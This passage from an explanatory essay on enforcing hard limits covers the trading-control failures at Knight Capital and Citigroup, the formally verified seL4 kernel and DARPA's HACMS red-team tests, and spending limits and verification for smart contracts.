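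## Knight Capital and Citigroup: hard limits in trading systems

American stockbrokers have had a legal duty since 2011 to keep limits on the orders they send to exchanges, and British and European firms have similar duties, but none of them has to prove that the limits hold. Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup's London broker in 2022 both had limits and still sent billions of dollars in mistaken orders. Neither firm had formally verified its controls, so these were not failures of formal verification. Knight had no program enforcing the limit that mattered, while Citigroup's programs enforced limits that were too high and applied to the wrong quantity.

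### The market access rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American stock markets. When the SEC (2010) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, some brokers let customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. Computers could send more than 1,000 orders a second. In the SEC's example, a faulty algorithm keeps ordering 300 shares at $20 each. If nobody notices for two minutes, it enters 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

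The rule requires brokers to set credit or capital thresholds in advance, for each customer and for the firm. Their controls must be "reasonably designed" to keep any order that would exceed a threshold from entering the market. The broker must also have direct and exclusive control over them, with a narrow exception for customers who are registered brokers themselves.

The rule comes close to meeting two of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. Checking orders before they enter the market corresponds to checking every access. The broker's exclusive control of the limits prevents customers from tampering with them, but does not stop the broker's own traders from doing so. The rule does not include the third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to analyse completely. Instead, the broker must describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year,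 and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The broker also sets the level of each threshold, which need only be "appropriate".

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, received large "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August 2012. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers, and nobody checked the work.

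Power Peg had a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was filled. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. On the eighth server, the flag therefore started a program that no longer stopped sending child orders when the parent order was filled.

The faulty code processed 212 parent orders. In 45 minutes SMARS sent millions of child orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in a settlement with the SEC, without admitting or denying the agency's findings about the failed controls.

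Knight checked orders mostly before they reached SMARS. The 212 parent orders were legitimate when they passed those checks, and SMARS then generated the mistaken child orders. The SEC found that Knight had no control comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that had entered it. Such a control could have enforced the invariant that the child orders for a parent, filled or still open, never add up to more shares than the parent ordered. Knight had a price check on orders in SMARS, but it did not apply to these 212, which had arrived before the market opened.

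A limit on the firm's positions could have contained the damage even if nobody understood the bug. When Knight's systems could not match a trade to an unfilled order, they put it in the 33 Account, to which Knight had assigned a $2 million limit. But the SEC found that Knight had not linked this account to automated controls on its overall exposure and had no firm-wide capital threshold that would stop new orders. The trades left Knight with positions totalling $6.65 billion, over 3,300 times the account's limit. At the average rate over the 45 minutes, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

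Even a linked limit could have failed if it counted only completed trades, because a program can send thousands of orders before the first trade appears in the account. Some of Knight's trading groups had limits, but these did not count open orders. A broker can avoid this problem by reserving the value of each order before sending it, as the bank does with transfers.

Knight had a monitoring program called PMON, which displayed positions after the trades had happened, but it had no automatic stop. PMON raised no automatic alerts about exposure and did not show the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. Senior staff saw positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, but the account held positions from several sources, and they could not quickly tell where these had come from. Before the opening, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails with the error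 "Power Peg disabled", but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. While looking for the fault, Knight left SMARS connected and removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

When the market access rule came in, Knight had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million after using test data in live trading. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow, much as Anderson's panel had doubted the value of repairing one flaw at a time. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that lost too much.

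### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London broker did have hard limits built into its order-entry program, PTE. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm a total of £61.6 million for failures in its controls. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces a mistaken order through the firm's systems.

A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. PTE had separate fields for a basket's value and its number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket came to about $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. The trader checked one of the totals on the screen, but the price feed for that total was down and PTE had used a price of −1 instead. The total was therefore −58,000,000, which looked right to the trader. Other fields showed the basket's correct value.

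PTE had two hard limits for each stock in a basket, $2 billion and 200 million shares. Its soft limits were much lower, at $50 million per stock, 30% of the stock's average daily trading volume, and $100 million for the whole basket. The order set off 711 warnings in a single window, which showed 18 at a time. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which cancelled 58 orders. Some of those orders had presumably exceeded both hard limits. The trader could cancel everything or press "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling through the list. A final window then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

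The orders went to CitiSmart, the firm's algorithmic trading system:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basket entered in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by PTE's hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Released for trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
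| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10, about 14 minutes after sending them. An index of European shares outside Britain fell within five minutes to just over 4% below its previous close, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The loss could have been much larger, but the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the day, so less than 1% of the $189 billion had been sold when the trader noticed.

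### A limit per stock and a limit per basket

The $2 billion limit worked as designed, since no order above $2 billion left PTE. Someone could have correctly proved this beforehand, but the proof would have shown little about the size of a basket.

If a basket has n orders and each is at most ℓ, their total can be as high as n × ℓ. For 349 stocks and a limit of $2 billion per order, that is $698 billion, more than the mistaken basket's $444 billion. If the trader had divided the money equally among the stocks, each order would have been about $1.27 billion and passed the limit.

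The limit stopped some orders only because the index gives more weight to large companies. An order exceeded $2 billion only if its stock made up more than 0.45% of the basket. The 58 cancelled orders averaged about $4.3 billion, while the 291 that passed averaged about $670 million. In the basket the trader intended, the average order would have been about $166,000, so the limit was about 12,000 times that size.

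Lowering the limit per stock still leaves room for a very large basket. Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million three days later, but 349 orders of that size add up to $87 billion. Keeping a basket of 349 stocks below $4 billion this way would require a limit of about $11.5 million per stock, which would block ordinary business. For example, in a legitimate $1 billion basket, a company with a weight of 3% requires a $30 million order.

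A limit on the basket's total value works better because it doesn't depend on how many stocks the basket contains. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the firm had never extended it to London. The mistaken basket was 111 times this limit, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled every order in it. The intended basket of $58 million would have passed. Citigroup added the $4 billion limit in London eleven days after the incident.

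The limit also has to calculate the total correctly. The $100 million soft limit applied to the whole basket, but it warned only that the total could not be calculated because market data were missing. A hard limit must refuse the basket in that case, even though this also stops legitimate trades whenever the data feed fails. A hard limit that relied on the faulty total of −$58 million would have let the basket through, just as a transfer rule without the condition a > 0 would allow a negative transfer.

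CitiSmart applied a hard limit of 95% of a stock's average daily volume to orders that bypassed its algorithms, but not to orders that went through them. According to the FCA, applying this limit to both would also have stopped the entire basket. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the firm had tested its controls one system at a time and never followed a trade through all of them. Doing so might have exposed the gap.

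### Warnings that did not stop the orders

The soft limits failed partly because of how PTE presented their warnings. A warning about a basket thousands of times too large appeared in the same list as hundreds of warnings about single stocks, and one click dismissed them all. Traders were also used to seeing the warning window. In a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader who closed it and sent a faulty order said afterwards that it often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. The firm's internal auditors had already reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

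The monitoring teams also failed to catch the error in time. The team that normally monitored the firm's own orders in CitiSmart was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it received. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later. The trader had found the mistake by chance while checking whether a colleague had booked the client's side of the trade correctly.

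Monitoring can also fail along with the control it relies on. In January 2021 Citigroup turned off some checks in its order router, XSOR, because CitiSmart already performed them. A software bug turned off several others, including the one for duplicate orders. In May the router began sending about 600 orders a second to an exchange for a single client order, and generated over a million before staff stopped it. Because the duplicate-order check was off, it could not raise an alert, and the exchange noticed the problem first.

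### Choosing the level

Even a limit that is always enforced gives no protection if it is set too high. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) announced a $12.5 million penalty for limits that were too high to be effective. Merrill Lynch allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could match more than two months of normal trading. Some of its trading strategies had limits of 25 million shares, which the firm cut to 50,000 after the investigation began. The SEC linked the weak controls to at least 15 market disruptions, including one in which Anadarko Petroleum's share price briefly fell 99%.

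Merrill Lynch's limits were hard blocks, according to *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a legal commentary from SEC Actions. It lists $250 million per order among the levels that were too high to be effective. Citigroup chose the same figure when it tightened its limit per stock in 2022. That wasn't necessarily a mistake, because Citigroup also had a limit on the basket and another based on trading volume. But a limit's usefulness is hard to judge from its dollar figure alone, because a $250 million order may be routine for the stock of one of the world's largest companies and absurd for that of a small one. A limit based on average daily volume adjusts to each stock, but it needs reliable data.

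Limits can also be too low. The client trade on 2 May 2022 gave Citigroup an exposure of about $1.075 billion, so a $500 million basket limit could have prevented the desk from hedging all of it in one legitimate order. If a limit often blocks such orders, traders ask for exceptions, split their orders, or press for a higher limit.

Citigroup's CitiSmart suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. The threshold was 5% until March 2020, when staff raised it to 15% because the COVID pandemic had made prices more volatile. Nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that a 5% threshold would have significantly reduced the amount sold. If Citigroup had given the increase an expiry date, the threshold would have returned to 5%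 unless someone decided otherwise.

Who can change a limit also matters. On another Citigroup system, which quoted prices to clients, traders changed the maximum trade size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval the firm's policy required. Only 31 of the changes were increases, and the traders did not know they needed approval. Still, a limit that traders can raise at will works as a soft limit, even if the program blocks every order above the current figure.

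### Regulators' expectations in 2026

European regulators have since become more specific about how these limits should work. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published guidance on supervising algorithmic trading under existing law. It lists pre-trade controls among the areas where national regulators had taken different approaches (ESMA, 2026). Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* traces this part of the guidance to a 2024 review that followed the "2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets", presumably the fall that coincided with Citigroup's orders.

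CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* reports that hard blocks are mandatory and soft blocks strongly recommended. The controls must cover every order sent to a trading venue and include limits on order value and volume. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* adds that firms should support the levels they choose with quantitative evidence and check orders cumulatively, so that nobody can avoid a limit by splitting a large order. With only a $4 billion limit on each basket, a trader could still send two baskets of $3.9 billion, one after the other. To limit the total, a firm has to add up orders over time, as the rolling window does for bank transfers.

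The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, has changed little. In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing a separate rule that protects the best quoted prices across exchanges. For Rule 15c3-5, Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) mentions only amendments that would remove references to the provisions the SEC would abolish.

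## seL4: a proved operating-system kernel

In the proof of the transfer cap, only an accepted request or midnight can change s, the sum already committed that day. On a real computer, s is a few bytes of memory on a machine that also runs other programs. If one of those programs can write to those bytes, a thief can send $1,000, use it to reset s to 0, and send another $1,000, even though the program that checks the cap works correctly each time. Proving the check therefore achieves little unless something prevents other programs from changing s.

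The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full access to the hardware and controls what everything else may do, including keeping programs apart. An attacker who finds a flaw in the kernel may gain control of the whole machine, and a kernel such as Linux has millions of lines of code in which to look for one. A microkernel is much smaller because it leaves drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs. Trustworthy Systems, a research group in Sydney, built seL4, a microkernel with 8,700 lines of C. In 2009 the group finished a machine-checked proof that the C code does what its specification describes. Because seL4 is so small, it comes much closer than GCOS III did to Anderson's ideal of a monitor that people can analyse completely.

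### Capabilities

On most desktop computers, a program runs with all the rights of the user who started it, so a game can read the same files as a banking program. In seL4, a program can use an object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a capability for that object. A capability is an unforgeable token that refers to one object and grants specific rights to it, such as "read" or "send". Dennis and Van Horn described the idea in 1966.

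Programs cannot forge capabilities because the kernel keeps each program's capabilities in a table in kernel memory, and the program can refer to them only by their position in the table. Suppose slot 3 of an app's table holds the right to send on channel E. When the app calls the kernel to send a message through slot 3, the kernel looks up the slot, finds the send right, and delivers the message to a program that may receive on E. If slot 4 is empty, a call through it fails. The app cannot refer to a channel that isn't in its table. A program can pass a capability to another program, but only through a channel that permits this.

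Capabilities also control access to memory. The kernel sets up the processor's address tables so that a program can reach only the blocks for which it holds capabilities, and the processor checks every read and write against those tables.

### A payment system with one way out

A payment system could use capabilities to protect the transfer cap. Its designer divides the software into three components:

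| Component | What its capabilities allow |
| --- | --- |
| Banking app, running on Linux in a virtual machine | Send requests to the limiter and receive replies |
| Limiter | Read and write s, use the signing key, send orders to the bank link |
| Bank link | Use the network card, pass messages between the limiter and the bank |

Suppose a thief takes over the app and all of Linux underneath it. He can send the limiter any request, but it refuses those for which s + a > L. He cannot reset s, because nothing in the virtual machine holds a capability to the memory that holds s, and he cannot bypass the limiter, because only it can send to the bank link. If he takes over the bank link as well, he can delay, drop or repeat signed orders. The bank ignores the repeats if each order has its own identifier, and it rejects altered orders because their signatures no longer match.

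The bank must also refuse any order that the limiter has not signed, because the kernel controls only one machine. Otherwise, a thief could order transfers from his own phone without attacking that machine.

This sketch adapts a drone design from Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. In their design, a small cryptography component is the only link between the outside world and the flight computer, and it forwards only authenticated commands. Klein and colleagues also point out that a diagram of such a system has a handful of boxes, but the running system has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one mistake among them could open a second route to the flight computer. Their tool, CAmkES, therefore generates the capabilities from the diagram, along with a proof that they allow only the connections between components that the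 diagram shows.

### What the theorems promise

The security theorems start from a policy, which lists the components and what each may do to the others. The first, authority confinement, guarantees that no component gains more authority than the policy gives it, whatever requests the components make. In the payment system, the app never gains the right to write to s, however many messages it exchanges with the limiter.

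Integrity means that a component can change only the data the policy allows it to change. A hijacked app can affect only its own memory and the messages it sends to the limiter. Together with the proof of the cap, this bounds what a thief inside the machine can send, provided the limiter's own program is correct.

Confidentiality means that a component cannot learn anything about another without permission, which protects the signing key. Schneider's monitors could not enforce such a rule directly, but a proof about the kernel's code can establish it. The theorem is a form of noninterference called intransitive, because it allows information to pass from the app to the limiter and from the limiter to the bank link, but not directly from the app to the bank link.

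The confidentiality theorem has stricter conditions than the integrity theorem. It applies only to groups of programs that run on the processor in separate time slots. The original result also required that devices neither write to memory directly nor interrupt the processor, according to a presentation by NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute that then housed the group. A network driver would therefore have to keep checking whether its card had received a message.

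### From specification to machine code

All these theorems are about an abstract specification, which describes what each request to the kernel does. The team connected the specification to the C code by refinement, the relation used in the Mondex proof. A more detailed design refines the specification, and the C code refines the design. The team wrote the proofs by hand, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked every step. Isabelle users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the team removed the last "sorry" from the proof of the C code on 29 July 2009.

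Refinement preserves integrity but not always secrecy, as the Mondex team warned. So before proving confidentiality in 2013, Murray and colleagues removed the choices the specification had left open, including which program runs next.

Klein et al. (2009) still had to assume that the compiler, which translates C into machine code, was correct. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's developers, calls this a real problem. The compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines and is probably buggy, and C is ambiguous enough that the compiler's interpretation of a line can differ from the proof's. On some processors, automatic tools now check that the compiled kernel behaves as the C code does under the proof's interpretation. This removes the compiler from the trusted computing base and closes the gap between design and program for the kernel, which Mondex had left open.

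### The cost, and which kernels have proofs

Trustworthy Systems says that designing, documenting, implementing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including much new research and new tools. The proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C and took 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. In *Paper Notes*, a reader's summary of the 2009 paper, Lin (2026) attributes about 11 person-years to the proof work specific to seL4. A second kernel could reuse some of the tools, so repeating the work would probably take less than 25 person-years.

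Developers have to update the proofs whenever they change verified code. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reported that the proofs had grown to more than a million lines by 2022. The proved properties differ by processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with the project's announcements up to autumn 2026. A dash means the project lists no finished proof.

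| Kernel configuration | C code meets specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, running guest systems | yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm, running guest systems | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | sources differ |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | yes | – | – | – |
| Arm, real-time versions | in progress | – | – | – |
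| 64-bit Intel and AMD | yes | – | – | – |

Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists a proof of the machine code for 64-bit RISC-V, but the configurations page doesn't. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in 2026.

The payment system runs Linux as a guest, and the 64-bit Arm configuration is the only one in the table that supports guest systems and has both security theorems. Its machine code has no finished proof, so a bank that chose it would have to trust the compiler. The bank would also have to run the kernel on a single processor core, because the multicore version is unverified.

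Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that someone who downloads seL4 doesn't necessarily have a verified kernel. Even a system built on a verified configuration doesn't automatically isolate its parts. If the designer gives the banking app a capability to the limiter's memory, seL4 will correctly let the app change s.

### HACMS: hackers against a helicopter

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested this approach on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Fisher's *DARPA's HACMS Program* describes how researchers first tried their tools on a quadcopter that all of them could use. Specialists then applied the tools to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a self-flying helicopter that only Boeing's engineers could access. The joint project for these two vehicles had a budget of US$18 million over four and a half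 years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*.

DARPA hired a red team of professional hackers, who in 2013 gained enough control of the original Little Bird to crash it or fly it wherever they liked. Its mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera, ran a single large program on Linux. A separate flight computer controls the motors and takes commands from the mission computer.

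Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding, in stages. They first moved the old software unchanged into a virtual machine on seL4, which added no security but made the next step possible. They then split it into several virtual machines connected by narrow channels. Finally, they rewrote the communication, cryptography and mission-management parts to run directly on seL4, and left the camera and WiFi software on Linux. The engineers secured a finished system, which Anderson had been pessimistic about, by changing what ran underneath the old software and rewriting only the critical parts.

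For the final test, the red team received all the code and documentation and access to all external communication. Boeing's side also gave them full control of the camera's virtual machine, to simulate a successful earlier attack on its Linux system. In February 2017 Little Bird took off from a Boeing site in Arizona and was attacked in flight by rogue camera software and a virus planted with a USB stick during maintenance. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter stayed on course and the safety pilot did not touch the controls. DARPA states that two test pilots were on board.

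The Lifeboat Foundation's repost *DARPA perfects hacker-proof computer code* reports that the red team had six weeks with the drone and failed to break Little Bird's defences. Cofer et al. (2018) also report successful red-team evaluations of the quadcopter. In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hackers' conference, and invited attendees to attack it. According to Gernot Heiser (2021), who is not a neutral source, they also failed.

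Anderson's warning about attack teams that find nothing applies here too, but the Little Bird result is stronger evidence than an ordinary failed break-in, because the attackers started inside the machine and the theorems predicted where they would be stopped. The test therefore also checked assumptions that the proof could not. The helicopter as a whole was still not proved secure, and Klein and colleagues concede that the argument from the kernel's theorems to the safety of the whole aircraft was informal. The rewritten parts used a language that rules out many kinds of crash, but nobody proved that their logic was correct, and the networking code was ordinary C.

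The kernel also does not check the content of the messages it allows. Someone who controls the camera can still send false pictures to the mission manager, which has to check what it receives. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack model that threatens drones protected only by the HACMS approach and drones protected only by in-flight monitoring. Klein and colleagues also excluded radio jamming from their quadcopter example.

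DARPA (2025) reports that parts of the American government and of the defence and commercial industries have adopted the HACMS tools. In a later DARPA programme, Collins Aerospace (2025) completed a first integration of seL4 into its software for autonomous aircraft.

### Assumptions beneath the proof

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must be true for the theorems to describe a real machine. The hardware must work as the model predicts, so the proof does not cover a cosmic ray flipping a bit of s. About 340 lines of Arm assembly code and about 1,200 lines of boot code must also be correct. The boot code loads the kernel and sets up its first state, and the kernel's proof, like the induction for the cap, depends on a correct starting state. People have carefully reviewed the assembly and boot code, but the current proofs do not cover them.

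Devices that write to memory directly are a more serious problem for the payment system. A network card usually saves time by copying incoming data straight into memory, at an address that its driver chooses. These writes do not pass through the processor's address tables, so the kernel's usual protection doesn't apply. A thief who controls the bank link's driver could tell the card to write zeros over s or to overwrite the kernel. Many machines have a second set of address tables for devices, which can block this, but none of seL4's verified configurations covers them. The designer has to verify the driver, choose a card that cannot write to memory, or add the device tables to the trusted computing base.

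The main gap in the confidentiality theorem is timing. The theorem covers secrets that leak through the kernel's stored data, but not those that leak through how long something takes. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so a program can measure its own delays to learn which data another program has used. Spectre, an attack disclosed in 2018, exploits the way processors guess their next steps and start them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the data it loaded stays in the cache. An attacker can provoke wrong guesses in which the data loaded depends on a secret, then recover the secret by timing memory reads.

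Spectre reads data without changing it, so it cannot reset s. But a thief who uses it to learn the limiter's signing key can sign orders on his own computer, where there is no limiter. The cap therefore depends on confidentiality as well as integrity. seL4 has had defences against Spectre and the related Meltdown attack on Intel-type processors since version 9.0.0, but the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases* lists these defences as unverified. Trustworthy Systems is working on a proof that the kernel can prevent leaks through timing. Sison's *Verification and cross-domain communication update*, an abstract for a talk on two years of this work, still describes it as ongoing.

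### Where the bugs turned up

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each lets several computers work together as one service. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved program to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the proved protocols.

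Other studies of verified software have had similar results. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* quotes a study from around 2011 that tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. The study found errors in the middle stages of every compiler except CompCert, which has a correctness proof and was tested for about six years of processor time. The Foundation also reports that nobody has found a violation of the specification in seL4's verified code since 2009. The Foundation is reporting on its own product, but the code is public and others have had years to look for violations. In the same period, developers found defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including boot code and code that relies on assumptions about the hardware.

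A defect in unverified code can still crash a verified configuration. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed one that affected every earlier version on 32-bit Arm, except where the kernel ran guest systems. A program with the right capabilities could make a block of memory unreachable and then request cache maintenance on it. The kernel crashed because it didn't check whether the block was still reachable. The proof had assumed that cache maintenance does not affect the kernel's behavior. The Foundation rated the defect critical, though components built with CAmkES never receive the capabilities needed to trigger it.

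In the payment system, such a crash could break the cap even though it moves no money. If the limiter keeps s only in memory and resets it to 0 on restart, a thief who can crash the machine at will can send another $1,000 after each crash. The limiter should therefore save the new value of s to permanent storage before it sends each order.

Other recent defects affected configurations without security proofs. The same release fixed a vulnerability on 64-bit x86 processors that let a guest system, helped by its supervising program, run its own code inside the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) had already fixed another defect in the kernel's support for guest systems on these processors. That defect could crash the kernel and had been present since version 4.0.0.

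For version 17.0.0, released in autumn 2026, developers audited the kernel code that the proofs do not cover, including unverified code in verified configurations. The Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the issues, but did not say how many or how Anthropic had found them. If AI tools make such searches easy, attackers can use them too, and leaving unverified code unaudited will become riskier.

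## Spending limits in smart contracts

seL4 can keep other programs away from the transfer cap's counter, but whoever owns the machine can still install a different kernel. A blockchain has no single owner of this kind. It is a shared record of balances and programs, and many computers, called nodes, each keep a copy. A smart contract is a program in this record that can hold money. When someone sends it a request, every node runs the program on the same input and updates its copy with the result. If the program refuses a transfer, the transfer does not happen, and a node that recorded it anyway would simply disagree with the rest.

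Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, can leave a contract only if the contract's own code sends it, so the designer has no other withdrawal channel to overlook. However, much of the money on blockchains is in tokens, which can also leave a contract in a second way.

### Allowances and wallet limits

A token is a currency defined by a smart contract. The contract stores how much everyone holds and lets holders grant allowances. If Alice gives an exchange an allowance of 1,000 tokens, the exchange can move up to that many of her tokens without asking again. For each transfer, the contract checks that the amount is no more than the remaining allowance, then subtracts it from the allowance. This is a hard limit, but a crude one, because it never refills and the exchange can send the tokens anywhere. Many applications ask for an allowance so large that it limits nothing, so that their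 users don't have to approve every payment.

Replacing one allowance with another creates a race. If Alice replaces 1,000 with 500, the exchange may see her request and take the 1,000 before the nodes process it, then take the new 500 as well. A request to subtract 500 avoids this, because it fails if the exchange has already used up the allowance.

A wallet module offers finer control. The money sits in a wallet contract, which normally pays only when, say, three of its five owners sign. The owners also authorise a small extra contract, the module, to make some payments without them. A delegate, such as an employee or an AI agent, sends it requests:

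```
pay(to, a):
    require caller = delegate
    require to is in recipients
    if now ≥ start + period:
        start ← now
        spent ← 0
    require 0 < a ≤ limit − spent
    spent ← spent + a
    send a tokens from the wallet to "to"
```

Suppose the limit is 1,000 tokens and the period is 24 hours. The delegate pays a listed supplier 600 tokens, and `spent` becomes 600. A second request for 600 fails the last check because only 400 remain. The nodes then undo all the transaction's changes, including any to other contracts, and the delegate loses only the fee for running it.

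This solves two problems from the bank example. The nodes agree on an order for the requests, so two simultaneous payments of 600 cannot interleave. If the token transfer fails, the increase in `spent` is undone too, so no reservation stays open. The module must still update `spent` before it sends the tokens, because sending can run code in other contracts, and that code may start a second payment before the first has finished.

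The delegate can still move almost 2,000 tokens within minutes, as with the bank's midnight reset. The limit counts tokens, so its dollar value changes with the token's price, and each kind of token needs its own limit. If the owners once gave an exchange an unlimited allowance, the exchange can take the tokens through the token's contract without the module's code ever running. Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024), a security review of a cryptocurrency exchange, lists a related flaw in which a contract failed to reset an approval, which let anyone drain the exchange's vault.

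### What a verifier checks

Many contracts go through audits, in which specialists read and test the code. Verification tools try to prove a stated property instead. For the module, the property might be:

```
paid = tokens that have left since start
       without the owners' signatures

for every state where paid = spent and spent ≤ limit,
for every function, caller and argument:
    run the function
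    if the nodes did not undo it:
        check that paid = spent and spent ≤ limit
```

This is the induction step from the transfer cap. The variable `paid` exists only in the proof, where it counts the tokens that actually leave. The check also has to cover the token contract's functions, because a proof that covers only the wallet and the module can succeed while an unlimited allowance is outstanding.

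The Certora Prover checks whether a contract written in Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, satisfies a given property. It turns the contract and the property into a logical formula, and a solver searches for a starting state and inputs that break the property. The solver finds a counterexample, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

The solver would find a counterexample here. Suppose the delegate has spent 600 tokens and the owners lower the limit to 500. No money moves, but `spent ≤ limit` is now false, and at the next payment the module computes 500 − 600. Token amounts in Solidity cannot be negative, and before version 0.8 this subtraction wrapped around to a 78-digit number, so the module would have approved a payment of almost any size. The transfer cap did not have this problem because nobody could change L. The designer can fix the module by checking that `spent`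 is below the limit before subtracting, and by restating the property as "no payment takes `paid` above the limit".

The Move Prover checks contracts written in Move, the language of the Sui and Aptos blockchains. Kuna Labs' *Sui Prover*, a developer's account, recommends it for properties such as correct rounding, access control and the absence of unexpected aborts. Noda (2026) reports in *Sui Prover Goes Open Source* that Sui developers now have a free version, and Runquist reports in *Prover Version 8.5.1* that Certora's tool also handles Sui contracts. Sui itself says formal verification cannot replace audits.

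### Cetus: a faulty overflow check

Cetus is an exchange on Sui where people trade against pools of tokens that other users have deposited. On 22 May 2025 an attacker drained about $223 million from these pools, according to the company's incident report, which The Block covered in *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*.

A depositor specifies how much "liquidity", or share of the pool, she wants, and the contract calculates how many tokens she must pay. Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) traces the error to one step of this calculation, which multiplies a number n by 2⁶⁴ by shifting its binary digits left by 64 places. The result must fit into 256 bits, so n has to be below 2¹⁹². Move aborts a program when an addition or multiplication overflows, but a left shift silently drops the digits that no longer fit. A library function therefore checked n before the shift,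 but its threshold was 2²⁵⁶ − 2¹⁹² instead of 2¹⁹², so it rejected only about one in 18 quintillion 256-bit numbers.

The attacker chose an amount of liquidity that made n slightly larger than 2¹⁹². The shift dropped the leading digit, and the contract charged one unit of the token. The correct charge was about 3 × 10²⁵ units, which is too large for the 64-bit result, so with a correct check the deposit would have failed. The attacker then withdrew the liquidity as real tokens.

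In one of these attacks, he first borrowed 10 million tokens from a pool to move the price. A pool can lend without collateral if the loan and repayment are in the same transaction, because the nodes undo the whole transaction if the borrower doesn't repay. The rollback that protects the wallet module also lets attackers briefly borrow large sums.

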